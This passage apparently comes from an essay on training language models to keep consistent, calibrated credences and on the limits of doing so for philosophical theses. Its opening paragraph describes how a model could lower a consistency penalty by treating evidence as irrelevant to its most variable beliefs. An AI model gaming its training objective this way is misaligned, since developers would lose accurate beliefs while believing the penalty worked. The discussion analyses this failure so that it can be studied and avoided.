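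Training on the penalty could encourage a model to treat evidence as irrelevant. Suppose its credence in A varies by 0.1 between sessions. If its credence in E is 0.8 given A and 0.3 given not-A, the credence implied for E varies by 0.05. If both conditional credences are 0.4, the implied credence stays the same. A model can therefore lower its penalty by treating evidence as irrelevant to the claims on which its credence varies most.

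More evidence helps only if the model treats it as relevant. With the original credences, seeing E happen should raise the credence in A from 0.2 to 0.4. Seeing five such events happen, if they are independent given whether A is true, should raise it to about 0.97, or to about 0.88 if it started at 0.05. A model that gives each event the same probability whether or not A is true can keep its original credence forever.

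Many scientific hypotheses fix the model's conditional credences. Given the hypothesis that a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads, the model should have a credence of 0.8 in heads. This is why the flips in *Self-CTRL* could correct the stated chances. Philosophical theses seldom make such predictions. Compatibilists and incompatibilists about free will can agree on every result in physics and neuroscience and still disagree about whether determinism excludes responsibility. Utilitarians and their opponents can expect the same consequences from a lie and disagree about whether it is wrong. A model is often right to treat most observations as irrelevant to these theses, and a developer can't reasonably penalize it for doing so.

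Whether insects are conscious is an intermediate case. Someone might expect conscious insects to be more likely to tend their wounds, and researchers can observe whether insects do this. But people who disagree about insect consciousness also disagree about how much evidence of consciousness this behavior provides, and observing more insects may not settle that disagreement.

One could also use philosophers' opinions as evidence. The question of whether most philosophers will accept a thesis in 2050 will resolve, and a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.8 if the thesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The gap between those numbers depends on the assumption that philosophical opinion tends to follow the truth. A model without that assumption can give 0.4 in both cases, and nobody has the answers needed to show that it is wrong.

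An anchor can help with such theses mainly through generalization, if practice at weighing evidence on scored questions also improves a model's judgment in philosophy. Developers could test part of this by withholding, during training, the answers to some factual questions that have little logical connection to the scored ones, then checking whether the model's credences on those questions improved. A good result would support the method for factual questions of that kind, but it would not show whether the improvement extends to questions about free will or ethics.
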